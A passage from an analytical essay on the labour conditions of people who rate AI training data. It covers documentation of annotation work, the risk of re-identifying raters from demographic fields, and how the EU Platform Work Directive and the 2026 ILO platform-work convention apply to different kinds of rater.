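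| Analysing the labels (4) | How did you define and check quality? Did you analyse disagreement? Did you look for its sources? How do individual answers relate to the final labels? | Whether another rule for combining the answers changes the result, if individual ratings are public |
| Releasing the data (5) | Could the labels change, and will you update them? What could make them less useful? Will you track or limit their use? Do annotators know how you share the data and about later changes? Can they withdraw? | Whether the labels are out of date and whether annotators agreed to their use |

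A developer could answer all 25 questions and still leave out much of what this research needs. No question directly addresses time limits, bonuses, monitoring, contract length or how many people lost their jobs over low agreement. Qian and colleagues criticize such frameworks for overlooking the disclosure of risks to workers. One question does cover those risks, but the answer is published too late to help someone decide whether to accept the task.

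Individual records would allow stricter tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's rater-state hypothesis is that distress shifts ratings, and testing it requires records of workload and exposure. According to them, outsiders can often get timestamps with preference data and sometimes rater IDs, but usually not these records.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies were using more documentation tools, but these often did not fit the particular product or stage of development. Practitioners had also begun to involve data annotators, with some friction. The review excluded studies whose only participants were crowdworkers, so it mostly presents the companies' side. It is also too broad to show what any particular 2026 model's documentation reveals about its raters.

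The 2022 InstructGPT paper is a useful minimum standard for how developers document rating work. It describes how the researchers selected raters, what instructions they gave, how often raters agreed and what some raters thought of the job. If developers also reported the time limit, the pay rule and the number of ratings per person, outsiders could compare projects much more closely.

### Raters' privacy

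The more a dataset reveals about each rater, the easier it is to identify that person. Suppose a developer publishes gender in two categories, age in five, country in ten and education in three, which makes 300 combinations. If each combination is equally likely, about 88% of raters in a pool of 40 will be the only person with theirs. With 3,600 raters, each combination would have about 12 people. Real pools are uneven, so raters from small groups can be easy to identify even in a large pool.

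Díaz and colleagues warn developers to guard against this when they publish demographic data. In their fictional project, the developer collects such data to study disagreement between groups, but takes steps to stop anyone linking it to responses. Taken literally, those steps would make the study impossible, because comparing groups requires some link between a rating and the rater's group.

Deleting names also does not hide raters from their vendor, which could match timestamps with its own records to find out who disagreed with the client. It would be better for the developer to give independent auditors the individual records in confidence and publish only the audit results. The developer could still publish the working conditions for each batch of labels, since a time limit or pay rule does not identify anyone.

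### Which raters the new EU and ILO rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, legally requires some of these protections. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts already under way, the presumption covers only work done from 2 December 2026.

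Other rules also cover freelancers. Platforms must explain what their automated systems monitor, why, and who receives the data. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the worker can demand a review and a written reply within two weeks. Workers also get a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives. For Outlier's raters, these rules would limit practices that noyb and former workers have complained about. But a ban on using automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers covers only those who are legally employees.

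The directive also bans platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects raters from intrusive surveillance, but it also prevents a vendor from using such a system to detect distress and offer a break, or to test the rater-state hypothesis. A vendor can still limit exposure by counting disturbing texts, which doesn't require analysing anyone's mood.

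The directive requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives figures on worker numbers and contract terms and, on request, average hours and income. These figures would be more useful to unions than to alignment researchers, who have no right to them under the directive and could not link them to a particular dataset.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as meeting the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft, and the French labour minister had admitted that France would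 be late. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them.

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a wider agreement, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). It covers platform workers whatever their employment status, including those who work online. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives data labelling and content moderation as examples of such work, and reports a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions.

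The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. The American government voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). Unions in Nigeria are campaigning for ratification, according to Nigerian Tribune's *ITUC-Africa, NLC, TUC, GIZ push for Nigeria’s ratification of ILO C193*.

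| Rater | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier freelancer in Italy | Yes, through Italian law | If Italy ratifies |
| Outlier freelancer in France | Once France passes its law | If France ratifies |
| Outlier freelancer in Kenya or the Philippines | No | If that country ratifies |
| Doctor rating for Mercor in the United States | No | Only if the United States ratifies |
| Moderator in an outsourcing firm's office in Kenya | No | If Kenya ratifies and the firm counts as a platform |

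The table treats Outlier and Mercor as platforms. They probably are, because they organise paid online work and use software to manage it. An outsourcing firm with ordinary employees may not be one, since the convention defines a platform partly by its use of automated decision-making. The EU directive requires the same level of protection for workers who go through an intermediary as for those who contract with the platform directly.

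The convention guarantees a minimum wage only to people in an employment relationship. For everyone else, including freelancers, governments need only consider one. The National Law Review overstates this protection when it writes that it applies regardless of how workers are classified. Governments can also exclude "limited categories" of workers or platforms if they give reasons. The International Trade Union Confederation sees a risk that some workers will lose out as a result, according to The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*.

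The EU directive covers only work done in the EU, wherever the vendor, the lab or the model's users are. A vendor could therefore avoid it by sending tasks outside the EU, much as Meta moved moderation from Kenya to West Africa during a court case. European raters would then have stronger rights but less work, and models would be trained on fewer European ratings.
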